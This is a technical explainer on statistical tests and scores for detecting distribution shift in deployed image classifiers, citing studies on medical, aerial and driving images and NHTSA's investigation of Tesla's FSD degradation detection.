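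MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(nm) Σ_{i,j} κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 1.00 = 0.18. A permutation test checks whether 0.18 is unusual by pooling all the images, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputing MMD². If b of B random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), so 4 out of 999 would give 0.005. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of images.

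A domain classifier is a network trained to tell source images from target images. Engineers split both sets in half, train the classifier on one half of each and test it on the other. Without a shift, the classifier does no better than chance, so with equal numbers from each set, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. At the 5% level, the test signals a shift if at least 61 out of 100 answers are correct, or 532 out of 1,000. The images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target can also help people see what changed. However, half of each target batch is used up in training, and each new batch needs a new classifier.

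### Testing the model's own outputs

Black box shift detection (BBSD) uses the deployed classifier to reduce each image to a few numbers. A classifier with ten classes gives each image ten softmax probabilities, and a separate KS test for each class compares the probabilities in the window with those in the reference set. This requires no extra training, and the system already computes the probabilities.

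Lipton, Wang and Smola developed the method in 2018 for label shift, where a simple argument supports it. If the appearance of each class stays the same, so does the probability p(ŷ|y) that the classifier predicts ŷ for an image of class y. The predictions in the target then have frequencies

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

If the matrix of probabilities p(ŷ|y) is invertible, different class mixes give different prediction frequencies, so a large enough window will reveal any label shift. Covariate shift can go undetected because the classifier may give new kinds of image the same outputs as the old ones.

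### How many images a test needs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared tests for detecting shift, and most later work starts from that comparison. It used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), and applied ten kinds of shift. These included three strengths of Gaussian noise, three strengths of combined rotation, translation and zoom, adversarial changes (tiny edits computed to fool a classifier), and the removal of images from one class, which is label shift. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the tests were run on between 10 and 10,000 images.

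BBSD with softmax outputs did best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. With only the predicted class, it detected 22% from 100 images. At that sample size, KS tests on raw pixels detected 36%, MMD on autoencoder codes 43%, and the domain classifier 21%, though the domain classifier reached 67% with 10,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the strict Bonferroni threshold.

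The averages conceal large differences between shifts. For BBSD with softmax outputs, the detection rates were:

| Images tested | All shifts | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts | 10% of images affected | All images affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 14% | 32% | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 28% | 0% | 21% | 54% | 15% | 41% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 38% | 82% | 25% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 66% | 96% | 54% | 84% |
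| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 76% | 100% | 66% | 86% |

A sample of 20 images revealed a large shift slightly more than half the time, but nearly half of the small shifts went undetected even with 10,000 images. The weakest noise was the hardest shift to detect and was found only 10% of the time with 10,000 images. The rate for any single kind of shift comes from only 30 runs, so differences of a few percentage points between kinds mean little.

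The formula for the KS test explains why the share of affected images matters so much. If a share π of the target images comes from a changed distribution r and the rest from p, then

F_q − F_p = π (F_r − F_p)

The true gap cannot exceed π, the share of images affected, however badly those images have changed. At π = 0.1, with ten dimensions and 10,000 reference images, the alarm threshold falls below 0.10 only when the window has about 310 images. Halving the share at least quadruples that number. The table's 25% detection rate for 100 images with 10% affected therefore seems high, probably mostly because two kinds of shift changed more than the stated 10%. One also altered half of the images, and the other left only pictures of a single class.

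*Failing Loudly* is an older study that used very small images. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated several of its experiments and reports that adversarial changes were especially hard to detect when they affected few images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested detection on aerial photographs in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. A small network trained on one collection fell from 98.2% accuracy on that collection to 84.4% on another. Detection generally improved with window size, but the Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images. This test adds up the squared gaps between the two cumulative distribution curves, whereas KS uses only the largest gap. So few images may have been enough because two separately collected datasets differ in many ways at once.

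The methods rank differently on medical images. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated shifts in 130,486 retinal photographs, and the domain classifier performed best. With windows of 100 images at equal resolution, it detected 45% of shifts in image quality and 94% of shifts towards patients with other eye conditions. MMD with a learned kernel detected 15% and 40%. KS tests on the disease classifier's outputs did well on the shift towards other eye conditions, which plausibly changes the predictions, but were weaker on most of the others.

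This result conflicts less with *Failing Loudly* than it seems to, because the two domain classifiers had different amounts of training data. When Rabanser and colleagues tested 100 images, they trained their classifier on 50 target images. Koch and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 separate target images before applying it to the window. A hospital that can wait for a thousand images therefore has good reason to train a domain classifier, while a system that must react within a hundred is better off testing its own outputs. The classifier also has to be strong enough. At full resolution, a standard 50-layer network detected 81% of the quality shifts from 100 images, and a shallow one detected 6%. People cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the ratio of men to women 79% of the time.

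Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital group, using 239,235 chest X-rays. An MMD test on autoencoder features and model outputs together detected the first wave, though with a delay. When they simulated a rise in the share of male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 only once the increase reached 40%. Kore and colleagues point out that a small provider may need months to take 4,000 X-rays, by which time the warning is of limited use.

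A detected shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, with one half of the rotation as the source and the other half as the target. The tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on both halves. They also found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had treated as random samples from one distribution. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. This shift was also harmless, although the p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

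CIFAR-10.1 is a counterexample. Its makers collected it as a new test set to match CIFAR-10, but many classifiers are less accurate on it, so *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) uses the pair to compare newer two-sample tests. According to *AutoSciDACT* (2025), earlier tests had already found strong evidence of a shift between the two. A low p-value looks the same for the tilted sixes as for CIFAR-10.1, so we need other methods, covered in a later section, to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

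### A shift that the reduction hides

A reduction maps many different images to the same K numbers, so some shifts do not change those numbers. Suppose the last layer of a classifier computes a single output, z = h₁ − h₂, from two internal features. If a new camera adds 5 to both features of every image, the features shift but z stays the same. A test on z would raise an alarm only at its false-alarm rate, however many images the window held.

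Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built such a shift for two public chest X-ray networks. The last layer of each computes outputs Wh + b from a list h of 1,024 features. They took the direction v in which the features of the reference images varied most, and removed the part of it that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺ W v

The symbol ⁺ marks a generalized inverse. Because W v_null = 0, adding any multiple of v_null to the features leaves the outputs unchanged. Badea and colleagues tried three sizes of this shift on each of two networks. An MMD test on 64 principal components of the features detected all six shifts, while the same test on five of the outputs detected none. They then chose a direction outside the 64 components that also left the five outputs unchanged, and the feature test missed all six of those shifts.

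Rabanser and colleagues had conceded that such cases are trivial to construct, but expected them to be very rare unless someone deliberately attacks the system. They may well be right about shifts that are exactly invisible, but nearly invisible shifts are not rare. Badea and colleagues also applied 30 ordinary changes, such as blur, rotation and lower contrast, and compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images for each change. The feature test detected 97% of these shifts and the output test detected 52%. In the median case, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that have no effect on the five outputs.

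Changes in the patient population can be just as hard to detect from the outputs. When Roschewitz and colleagues varied the share of women in sets of chest X-rays, output tests detected under 5% of the shifts, no better than their false-alarm rate. Tests on features from self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabeled images, detected 85% of these shifts on average from 250 images and all of them from 1,000. A network trained this way on everyday photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better.

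However, output tests sometimes detect a shift better than feature tests do. Roschewitz and colleagues found output tests clearly stronger for changes in disease prevalence, and feature tests detected fewer than half of those changes. Badea and colleagues added constant offsets directly to the outputs of two other networks. The output test detected the two larger offsets on both networks, and the feature test detected none. The outputs carry only a small part of the information in the features, so other variation in the features can hide a change that affects only the outputs.

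### Why video frames cause false alarms

All of these p-values are valid only if the images are independent draws. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a window of them contains far less information than the same number of independent images.

A window of 1,000 video frames, about 33 seconds, might show ten scenes with 100 almost identical frames each. It then contains only about ten independent observations. Ten random draws from the source typically differ from the source distribution by a KS gap of about 0.26, well above the threshold of 0.057 for 1,000 independent images, so the test would raise an alarm on almost every such window even without a shift.

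A permutation test fails for the same reason. Shuffling single frames spreads every scene over both groups, which makes the groups far more alike than two real stretches of video would be, so the actual statistic looks extreme. Shuffling whole scenes fixes this. Roschewitz and colleagues did the same with mammograms, which come four to an exam, and kept each exam's images together in both the sampling and the permutations. Using one frame per scene also works. Neither remedy adds information, so the window still counts as ten observations.

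Independent scenes don't solve the whole problem, because half an hour of driving on one motorway really does differ from a reference set collected over a year in several cities. An alarm would be correct but useless. It is more practical to compute the statistic for past stretches of normal driving of the same length and raise an alarm only when a new window's value exceeds 95% of theirs. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated streams as an open problem, and their detection rates all come from randomly drawn images.

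### Identifying the type of shift

A test can detect a shift without showing whether the images or the class frequencies have changed, and the two changes need different remedies. Roschewitz and colleagues tell them apart without target labels by using the different strengths of output and feature tests.

The method first runs a KS test on each of the model's C outputs and one MMD test on self-supervised features, with a Bonferroni correction over all C + 1 p-values. If these tests detect a shift, it estimates the prevalence of the disease in the window from the model's outputs, resamples the reference images to match that prevalence, and repeats the tests. For example, if 10% of the reference patients have pneumonia and the estimate for the window is 30%, the new reference set would contain 30% pneumonia cases. If the features of the new reference set no longer differ significantly from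 those of the window, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, covariate shift is present. The method then infers that prevalence changed as well if the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

The study covered chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of the prevalence shifts and 85% of the mixed shifts. With 500 images (250 exams for mammograms), it correctly identified 89% of the changes in scanner or image source. Accuracy on mixed shifts ranged from 100% on retinal photographs to 75% for a combined change in sex ratio and prevalence in one X-ray collection.

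The method wrongly treats a non-significant difference as no difference. In a small window, a slight covariate shift can fall below the threshold after the resampling, and the method then attributes the whole shift to prevalence. The estimate of prevalence is also less reliable when the images have changed, because it assumes that each class still looks the same. Even when the method correctly identifies a covariate shift, it doesn't show whether the scanner or the patients changed. No method that uses only images can detect a pure concept shift, because the images stay the same.

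Detecting concept shift takes some labels from the target. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure each kind of change by a Kullback–Leibler divergence from source to target. The total splits in two ways, which match the two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

A domain classifier that uses only images estimates KL(x), and one that also uses labels estimates KL(x, y). Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives an estimate of the change in p(y|x). In one experiment, the source was MNIST, and digits from USPS, a similar collection, made up a growing share of the target, up to half. The tests detected changes in p(x) and p(x|y) but not in p(y) or p(y|x), which is the pattern of covariate shift.

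Each dataset in that experiment had about 3,100 images, and only a tenth of them were used for testing, so a small change in p(y|x) could have gone unnoticed. The test for p(y|x) also needs a good model of the source labels given the image. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the test's false-alarm rate can exceed α by as much as the error of that model, which may be large for complex images. Their divergences are defined only when the target distribution's support lies within the source's.

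### Later detectors

Newer methods mostly keep the same procedure and replace the K numbers. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, take them from inside the classifier. For an image x, let G(x) be the matrix of all the products of a weight and its incoming activation in one layer. For each class i, the method averages this matrix over the mᵢ training images xⱼⁱ of that class and measures how far x is from the average:

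MAGDiff(x)ᵢ = ‖ G(x) − (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ G(xⱼⁱ) ‖

Ten classes give ten distances, which MAGDiff tests for a shift using KS tests with a Bonferroni correction. BBSD runs the same tests on softmax outputs, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of using distances instead. Averaged over datasets, shifts and strengths, MAGDiff detected 41% of shifts from 100 images and 80% from 1,000, compared with 25% and 59% for softmax outputs. The gap was widest for blur. With half of the MNIST images blurred at the highest strength, MAGDiff detected the shift 92% of the time from 100 images, compared with 5% for softmax outputs.

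The results depend on which layer the distances come from. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, distances from the last layer did slightly worse than softmax outputs (45% against 46%), while distances from two layers earlier reached 54%. For label shift, Arnal and colleagues found no improvement, as they had expected, because the outputs already summarize the network's information about the class.

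All of these experiments involve ten classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000, the Bonferroni threshold for BBSD drops to 0.00005, which makes small windows a problem. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by testing only the model's confidence. From the reference images they compute ten confidence thresholds, each with a lower bound bⱼ on the share of source images that exceed it. If ĉⱼ is the share of images in the window that do, the statistic is the average shortfall:

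V = (1/10) Σⱼ max(0, bⱼ − ĉⱼ)

With a 50-layer network and windows of 50 images, the method distinguished shifted windows from unshifted ones with an AUC of 95%, compared with 87% for KS tests on softmax outputs. With windows of 1,000 images, the KS tests reached practically 100%, so the method's advantage is in small windows. It also needs far less time and memory, because after setup it stores only the thresholds and bounds. With a simulated reference set of a million images, one check took about half a millisecond, while the KS tests took 95 seconds.

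However, V counts only shortfalls. If a shift makes the model more confident, for instance because a misleading cue has become more common, every share stays above its bound and the detector does not flag the shift.

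## Detecting degraded images one at a time

The tests described so far all need a window of images, which takes time to fill. At 30 frames a second, a 16-frame window takes about half a second and a 64-frame window just over two seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels about 16 metres while the smaller window fills and 65 metres while the larger one does. If the monitor keeps only one frame a second, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, the car travels almost half a kilometre before the 16-frame window is full. A car or drone may have to react sooner, so engineers also use scores that need only one image.

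### Scores from a single image

For each image, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max_k p_k, which is the model's confidence in its prediction. A detector flags an image when this score falls below some threshold. The score takes almost no computation, but it depends only on the differences between the logits. For example, the logits (8, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3) both give the winning class a probability of 99.7%. The maximum logit, max_k z_k, falls from 8 to 4, so it can reveal a weaker response even when the probabilities stay the same.

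The Mahalanobis distance uses the features h(x) that the network computes just before its logits. From the training images, engineers calculate the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The score of a new image is its squared distance from the nearest class average,

d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

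and a large value raises an alarm. The inverse covariance adjusts for how much variation is normal. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in a direction where the features have a variance of 1, but 25 where the variance is 0.01. This score can therefore pick up changes that alter a network's features but not its outputs, like the ones that Badea and colleagues constructed.

None of these scores measures shift itself. A model can have low confidence on a sharp daylight picture of a fox because a bush hides half the animal, and it can have high confidence on a foggy picture in which it mistakes a rock for a bear.

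### What the error rates mean

Studies usually report two figures for a detector. One is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for the pneumonia models. Here it is the probability that the detector rates a random shifted image as more suspicious than a random source image. It doesn't depend on which class counts as positive.

The false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) depends on which class is treated as positive. If shifted images are positive, the threshold is set to flag 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of source images flagged by mistake. If source images are positive, the threshold is set to accept 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of shifted images accepted by mistake. An FPR95 of 0.83 can therefore mean that the detector flags 83% of source images or that it misses 83% of shifted images.

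In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) count shifted images as positive when they compute FPR95, although the "positive" in their title refers to source images. Almansour and Tonguz define FPR95 without saying which class is positive, so the calculations below cover both cases.

### Results on aerial photographs

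Almansour and Tonguz trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, and tested them on two independently gathered collections, AID and UC Merced. They kept only the classes shared by each pair of collections, so each network has two slightly different source accuracies.

| Network | RESISC45 → AID | RESISC45 → UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
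| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

The networks were within a point of each other on source images, but on UC Merced the best was seven points ahead of the worst.

They then scored single images with six methods from an open-source library. For ResNet-18 on UC Merced, the results were:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
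| Maximum softmax probability | 0.724 | 0.830 | 0.25 ms |
| Maximum logit | 0.726 | 0.834 | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 0.854 | 3.71 ms |
| NCI | 0.726 | 0.880 | 0.67 ms |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 0.839 | 0.69 ms |
| ASH | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.99 ms |

NCI compares an image's features with the weights of the last layer. ReAct caps unusually large activations before it computes a score, and ASH removes a large share of the activations. The Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC but a worse FPR95 than plain softmax confidence. This is possible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 uses only one.

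Suppose a drone's camera records 30 frames a second. If shifted images are the positive class, an FPR95 of 0.83 to 0.88 means 25 or 26 false alarms a second during ordinary flight. Requiring ten alarms in a row would hardly help, because even if the frames were independent, a run of ten false alarms would occur after about a second on average. If source images are the positive class, the detector produces 1.5 false alarms a second and misses 83% to 88% of the shifted images.

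A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more shifted images. A threshold that allows one false alarm an hour allows one in 108,000 frames. If the scores of source and shifted images followed bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.77, that threshold would catch about one shifted frame in 1,600, or roughly one a minute. This is far too slow for a vehicle that has just flown or driven into smoke.

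### Why windows detect more

A better score may not solve the problem, because a single image often fits both distributions. Gabetni and colleagues use a standard result for the lowest error rate that any detector can reach on an equal mix of source and target images:

lowest error = ½ (1 − TV(p, q))

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all images. In the earlier example, the share of day images falls from 90% to 50%, so TV is 0.4. Even a detector that recognizes night perfectly is wrong 30% of the time, because it misses the half of target images that show day and wrongly flags the tenth of source images that show night. Its AUROC is 0.70, close to the figures for the aerial photographs.

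Five or more night images appear in 1.7% of windows of 16 independent images from the source, and in 96% of those from the target. The detector is the same one used on single images, but a window combines the evidence from all 16.

Almansour and Tonguz judged that their tests on windows of 16 to 64 images detected shift better overall than tests on single images, but some tests needed many more images than others. A test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, detected few of the shifted windows when the windows were small. The comparison with single images is only approximate, because it compares the share of shifted windows detected with an AUROC, without a matching false-alarm rate.

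Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Every single-image score took less than 4 milliseconds, and a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. The window tests generally took longer, and their speed depended on the software as well as the statistical method. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in the library Alibi Detect than in NannyML, and Alibi Detect's MMD test, which ran on a GPU, was faster than the tests that ran on a CPU. All these times were measured on data-centre hardware and exclude loading the images, running the network and filling the window, which on a drone would probably be the slowest step.

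### Weather and camera settings

Aerial collections differ in many ways at once, so they don't show which changes a single-image score can detect. Gabetni and colleagues tested the same scores on four variants of ImageNet. The AUROCs were:

| Score | New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | Generated pictures (GenImage) | Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | Paintings and sketches (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
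| Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Maximum logit | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The scores did little better than chance on new photographs and generated pictures. Corrupted images were easier to detect, but a softmax threshold that caught 95% of them also wrongly flagged 71% of ordinary images.

Unlike these scores, their own method, S-PUNA, uses a pool of unlabelled images, some source and some shifted. It starts by marking the pool images closest to known source images as source and the most distant ones as shifted. Then it repeatedly adds the images that most clearly belong to one group or the other, until the features of the shifted group stop becoming more varied. A small classifier learns to separate the two groups and can then score one image at a time. The method takes its features from the middle of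 the network, since the last layers specialize in telling classes apart and lose much of the information about how an image looks.

S-PUNA raised the average AUROC on the four ImageNet variants to 0.98, or 0.92 when only 5% of the pool was shifted. On ACDC, a set of driving images taken in normal and adverse conditions, it reached 0.83, which means it ranked a normal image as more shifted than an adverse one about one time in six. That is a modest result for changes that people notice at once. The pool also has to contain the kind of shift the detector is meant to find. A detector trained with corrupted images averaged only 0.64 on the other three ImageNet variants, so a pool of rainy images may not help much in detecting dusty ones.

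Corruption benchmarks edit finished pictures, but real changes in light and exposure affect a picture as it is taken. To test such changes, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset, described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different sensor sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures. With the lamps on, a ResNet-50 that scored 86.3% on the original pictures scored 79.0% under the five best camera settings and 4.5% under the five worst.

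The five detectors in the study were meant to accept photographs the classifier got right and reject those it got wrong. Softmax confidence and two related methods, ODIN and ReAct, did this better than the newer ViM and ASH. ViM accepted many photographs even under settings where accuracy was close to zero, yet it was the best of the five at flagging objects from classes the classifier had never learned. Baek and colleagues suspect that research has favoured this second task and neglected changes in light and camera settings. No method in their comparison was good at both tasks, so a detector's score on unfamiliar objects does little to predict how well it will handle glare. However, their photographs show a flat, glowing screen, and light falls differently on real objects.

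### Tesla's degradation detection

Millions of cars already depend on a detector of this kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras, under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced "degradation detection", which is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras.

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust prompted the investigation, and one of them killed a pedestrian.

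By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a system that failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes with missing or late alerts. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. There may be more such crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

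Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA then turned the investigation into an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). It has doubts about both the original and updated detectors, and plans to examine six more recent incidents. In March it did not yet know which cars had the update.

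NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in July. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the figures an outsider would need to judge the detector: its thresholds, its counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. It also asks for the times between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognizing it, the alert, and the handover to the driver. AUROC and FPR95 don't measure this delay, and even a detector that classifies every frame correctly is no use if the warning comes too late for the driver to react.

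NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. It wants to know what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes caused the system to miss real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying but real ones easier to miss. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, the agency thinks drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

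Tesla says publicly that cameras are enough. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA's request for information asks the company to justify that post. An AI-generated article from a Chinese car outlet, 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, reports that Musk opposes radar because he argues that conflicting readings from different sensors are more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor.

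Tesla also cites its crash record, which Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives, using the company's figures, as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. These averages are weak evidence about safety in fog or glare. If 1% of miles involve poor visibility and crashes are ten times as frequent on those miles, the overall crash rate rises by only 9%.

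Tesla's answers to the July request were due on August 12, 2026. On December 5, 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as open. It also says FSD v15, released in November, has improved speed control for bad weather.

### Covariate shift or a blinded camera

Some of these failures may be ordinary covariate shift. If a person can make out the vehicle through the haze in the same frame, the right label has not changed, and the software failed to use information that the camera recorded. Such frames may have been rare in the training data, in which case adding more of them could help.

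If low sun saturates the pixels where a vehicle would appear, the frame looks the same whether the road is empty or blocked. As with the pedestrian hidden in fog, retraining cannot recover what the camera did not record, even if p(y|x) stays fixed. The car then has to slow down, warn the driver or use another sensor. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers both glare and fog, since it includes any light source or airborne matter that the car cannot clear and that keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead.

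The public documents do not show which of the two happened in the nine crashes. The cases where FSD lost track of a vehicle are especially hard to classify, because earlier frames had shown it. A single blank frame contains no evidence of a vehicle, but a system that also uses the previous two seconds of video has good evidence that the vehicle is still there. Investigators could test this by asking people to mark the vehicles in the crash footage, first in single frames and then in short clips. NHTSA has asked Tesla for that footage.

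Whether photon counting helps also depends on where the information is lost. When a camera processes the sensor's signal into a picture, it can discard detail in very bright areas. Reading the raw signal could recover that detail, but not detail in pixels that had already reached their maximum or light that fog had scattered before it reached the lens. Baek and colleagues make the general point that the sensor's original signal limits what later processing can achieve. Changing the exposure can do more because it takes effect before the sensor records anything. In their experiment, a small network scored 51.4% on photographs taken with automatic exposure and 83.8% with the best manual settings, although they chose those settings after seeing the test results.

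## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels

The images a deployed model receives change all the time, as seasons pass, lenses get dirty and manufacturers update camera software. Many of these changes do not affect accuracy, and engineers who are alerted to every one soon ignore the alerts. They need to know about harmful shift, which lowers the accuracy of the particular model they are running, and they usually need to know before anyone has labelled the new images.

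Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how often standard detectors raise an alarm when accuracy has barely changed. Their main examples are tables of data, not images. The models are prior-fitted networks, which take a labelled table as input and predict the labels of new rows without any further training. On four of the tables, accuracy changed by less than five points between source and target, but most detectors separated the two almost perfectly. The last five columns give each detector's AUROC:

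| Table | Change in accuracy | Nearest neighbours | MMD | Mahalanobis | Energy | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Folktables (census income) | −3.1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

(The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training examples, and energy is a score that combines all the logits.)

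The study counts a shift as harmless if accuracy falls by less than about 4.8 points. That threshold comes from sampling error, not from a judgement about what users could tolerate, and a bank might well care about losing 4.4 points. Adult, a table of census incomes, is a clearer example of a harmless shift. Accuracy on it rose by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 standard detectors still raised an alarm on practically every batch.

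Nguyen and colleagues also tested a few image collections, using a pretrained network to convert each picture into a row of features. Only one of these shifts counted as harmless, the one on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, which caused a 4.5-point drop. Three detectors (nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and H-divergence) raised an alarm on every batch of it. So the problem isn't confined to tabular data, though one borderline collection is weak evidence about images.

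The covariance identity explains why this happens. The damage depends on which images the model tends to get wrong, and comparing images can't reveal that, so a detector of harmful shift has to involve the model. The same drift can even be nearly harmless for one model and damaging for another. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) shows this with a bound on how much a model's risk can vary over time. The bound depends on the speed of the drift multiplied by the slope of the model's output in the direction of the drift. If a model's score rises by 5 for each unit of brightness and does not depend on hue, a one-unit drift in brightness moves the score by 5, and a one-unit drift in hue leaves it unchanged. Landers tested the idea on gas sensors and other measurements, not on images, but the same geometry applies to images.

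### Training models to disagree

Networks that fit the source data equally well can still give conflicting answers on very different images, so there is less reason to trust the one that happens to be deployed. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced, measures how much room for disagreement a set of new images leaves:

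1. Take the deployed model f, its labelled training images and N unlabelled target images.
2. Make a copy of f and train it further, so that it still gives the right labels on the training images but gives a different answer from f on the target images. Stop early if performance on held-out source images drops by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the target images on which the copy now disagrees with f, and train another copy on the rest. Use at most five copies.
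4. Compute the disagreement rate φ, the share of the N images on which at least one copy disagrees with f.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times with N fresh source images in place of the target images. Raise an alarm if φ for the target images exceeds 95% of these values.

For example, the copies might learn to disagree with f on 14 of 20 target images. If they disagreed with f on more than 9 of 20 source images in only five of the hundred rounds, the test raises an alarm. Engineers can run step 5 before deployment because it needs only source data.

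The copy g minimizes a sum of two losses. On the n training images it is ordinary cross-entropy. On the target images it is a "disagreement cross-entropy" d, with a small weight λ:

loss = 1/(n + N) × [ Σ_source −log g(y|x) + λ Σ_target d(x) ]

d(x) = −1/(C − 1) × Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log g(c|x)

Here C is the number of classes. The term d is smallest when g gives no probability to the class that f predicted and spreads the probability evenly over the others. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(N + 1), reasoning that disagreeing on all N target images should then count for less than getting one more training image right. A variant of the test averages the probabilities from f and all the copies, then compares the entropy of these averages between target and source images.

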